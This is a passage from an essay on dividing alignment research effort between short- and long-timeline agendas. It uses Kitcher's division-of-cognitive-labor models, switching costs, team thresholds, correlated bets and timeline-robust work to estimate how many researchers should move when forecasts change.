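where *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>L</sub> are the numbers of people on the two agendas. One more person on the short-timeline agenda adds about *pa*/*n*<sub>S</sub>, and one more on the other adds about (1 − *p*)*b*/*n*<sub>L</sub>. If these differ, the field gains by moving someone to the agenda where they would add more. At the best division they are equal, which gives

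$$\frac{n_S}{N} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Each agenda's share of effort should be proportional to the probability of the timeline it targets times its leverage. The table shows how the shares change when news raises the probability of short timelines from 30% to 40%.

| Leverage of short timelines relative to long | Share at 30% | Share at 40% | Researchers moved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 40% | 10 |
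| 1.33 times | 36% | 47% | 11 |
| Double | 46% | 57% | 11 |
| Four times | 63% | 73% | 10 |

The 1.33 row combines both sides of the argument about leverage. It applies if people can reduce risk twice as much on short timelines as on long ones, but the future they save is worth two-thirds as much.

Leverage strongly affects how many people should be preparing for short timelines before a surprising result, but it barely affects how many should switch after one. People who disagree about leverage can therefore agree on how far the field should shift in response.

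### Who should move

The field can shift a tenth of its effort, but few people can work well on two agendas at once, so each researcher has to either switch or stay. Suppose the two agendas have equal leverage, with 30 people on the short-timeline agenda and 70 on the other. If the probability of short timelines rises to 40%, one more person is worth 0.4/30 on the first agenda and 0.6/70 on the second, so the first researcher to switch becomes 56% more productive. That advantage shrinks with every switch, and the tenth person gains almost nothing. The argument that even a 30% chance of short timelines can make them the priority therefore applies to the next person choosing an agenda, and it stops being right once enough people have followed it.

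Switching costs reduce the number further. If retraining takes one of a researcher's five remaining useful years, the new agenda has to be at least 25% more productive to make up for it, and only about five of the ten moves are worthwhile. If retraining takes three months, about nine are. The people who can switch most cheaply should therefore move first, for example an interpretability researcher who already knows how to train the probes that a monitoring project needs. (Each of them still has to check whether waiting for more evidence would be better, as in the earlier calculations of switching thresholds.)

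In this model, the field loses little by moving slowly. If it ignored the news and kept its 30–70 division, it would lose as much value as if two of its 100 researchers had quit. If ten people moved and each lost a fifth of their remaining output, the lost output would also equal that of two researchers, so the field would gain almost nothing. Moving only the first five would provide roughly three-quarters of the benefit with half the lost output.

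Newcomers can account for much of the remaining reallocation because they have no old agenda to leave. If a field of 100 grows by 20% in a year and 18 of the 20 recruits join the short-timeline agenda, that agenda will grow from 30 people to 48, or 40% of the field, without anyone switching. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that in science generally, most reallocation should happen through training and hiring because established scientists find it hard to change methods.

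If a result suggests that time is short, those 18 places should go to people who can start almost at once, such as experienced engineers, because a student who needs four years of training can't help on a three-year timeline. Delaney suggests that people in AI companies and important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and high school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Benjamin Todd made a similar point to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026, contrasting a new graduate with a senior official.

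### How scientists spread themselves out

If every researcher chose the agenda that looked best, the whole field could change direction at once. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with an invented example set in 1787. The evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each chemist has judged the evidence correctly, but the community has abandoned a theory that is almost as well supported as its rival.

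Kitcher thought it fortunate that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out. On this view, a researcher who believes timelines are probably short can still be right to work on an agenda for long ones, because enough colleagues are already working on the more likely case.

His model has *N* scientists looking for the structure of a molecule by two methods. With *n* people, a method succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited people and *k* is how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods can't both work. The best number of people on the first method is then

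$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 100 scientists, *k* is 0.02, and *p* is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 52%. If 67 use it and 33 use the other, the chance is 59%.

Kitcher's formula can also be used to check the logarithmic rule, with *p* as the probability of each timeline and equal leverage for both. If *k* is 0.02, a rise in one timeline's probability from 30% to 40% moves 11 researchers in 100, close to the earlier figure of ten. If extra people stop helping sooner (*k* = 0.05), it moves only four, and if they go on helping for longer (*k* = 0.01), it moves 22. Ten is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, and a funder who knows how crowded an agenda is can improve on it.

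Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher also asked what might lead them to spread out. Scientists who cared only about using the best method would all pick the same one. But if each wants the credit for the discovery, and only one person can get it, some will prefer the less crowded method because they would have fewer competitors. In the example above, about 91 people would choose the better method and nine the other. The chance of success would be 55%, compared with 52% if everyone chose the better method and 59% under the best division.

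Strevens (2003) develops this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and Strevens explains this custom as a socially beneficial way to divide effort among research programmes. But these models assume that scientists know how many colleagues are on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. On a project page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, the models behaved in qualitatively different ways. They conclude that the models don't show that the priority rule produces the best division.

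Credit is probably an even weaker guide to dividing effort in alignment. A theorist preparing for 2040 may wait many years for recognition, while someone who finds a flaw in this month's model gets it immediately. Large funders are better placed to sustain unfashionable agendas, because they can see how many people work on each one and pay for another person to join.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that even one person on an agenda is useful, but some agendas need a minimum team. Suppose a field has ten researchers and each of its two agendas needs six to produce anything. If four work on one agenda and six on the other, the four produce nothing. The field can run only one agenda, so everyone should work on the one for the likelier timeline. If switching were free, a small change in the evidence should move all ten when the two timelines are about equally likely. Kitcher gets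 a similar result when returns rise slowly until a method has a critical mass of people. If their community had been small enough, the chemists of 1787 would have been right to change sides together. A funder who wants to cut an eight-person theory group by three should first ask whether five people can still do the work, and either close the group or leave it alone if they can't.

Correlated bets cause a different error. If three agendas have equal probability and leverage, the rule gives each a third of the field. But if two of them are different ways of checking a model's written reasoning, a new training method that makes that reasoning unreadable would make the work of two-thirds of the field useless at once. If the two agendas largely duplicate each other, the rule should count them as one and give them half the field in total. Agendas that rely on handing their work to AI are also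 correlated, because they all fail if the AI isn't trustworthy.

Too many researchers can also switch agendas when everyone reacts to the same news. Suppose all 70 researchers on the long-timeline agenda notice that the short-timeline agenda has become more valuable, and 30 of them move when only ten should. The short-timeline agenda then has 60 people instead of the ideal 40, and adding a researcher to the long-timeline agenda is worth 2.25 times as much as adding one to the short-timeline agenda. This overshoot does the field as much harm as losing eight researchers, almost four times the harm of ignoring the news.

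Funders can prevent this by announcing how many new places they will pay for. Without a funder, each of the 70 could in theory move with a probability of one in seven, so ten would move on average, and usually between seven and 13. Few people would choose a career by lottery, but differences in skill and opinion also lead some to move and others to stay, which is why Kitcher preferred that some scientists be a little slow to see which theory is ahead.

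Those differences help less when everyone gets their opinions from the same people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. A field that has moved 30 people because of a shared mistake will have to move many of them back.

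### Work that pays off on any timeline

One way to avoid duplicating effort is to favour work whose value depends little on how soon advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues, who checked and revised a text drafted mostly by language models, separate investments that are useful across timelines from strategies that suit only some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, forums for international coordination and, for AI companies, safety research. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if timelines are short, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if they are long.

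Adding work that is useful on both timelines means fewer researchers have to switch agendas when the probability of short timelines changes. Suppose a third agenda, such as building better tests of AI systems, has 80% of the leverage that each specialised agenda has on its own timeline, but has it on both. Under the rule, it gets 44 of every 100 researchers whatever the probability of short timelines. If that probability rises from 30% to 40%, about six researchers have to move between the other two agendas, compared with ten if the third agenda didn't exist.

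Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations wouldn't be ready if human-level AI arrived within a few years, so they advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. They also present the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, but note that it could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions if taken to extremes.

For strategies that do depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the developments that should prompt a reassessment, such as AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without help. They don't want such a trigger to set off a response automatically, because AI has passed many impressive milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The reassessment itself can still be automatic. AI agents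 had arguably met the software trigger before the report came out, by building a web browser and a C compiler. A funder that adopted this trigger in April should therefore have immediately reviewed how it divides its effort between short and long timelines.
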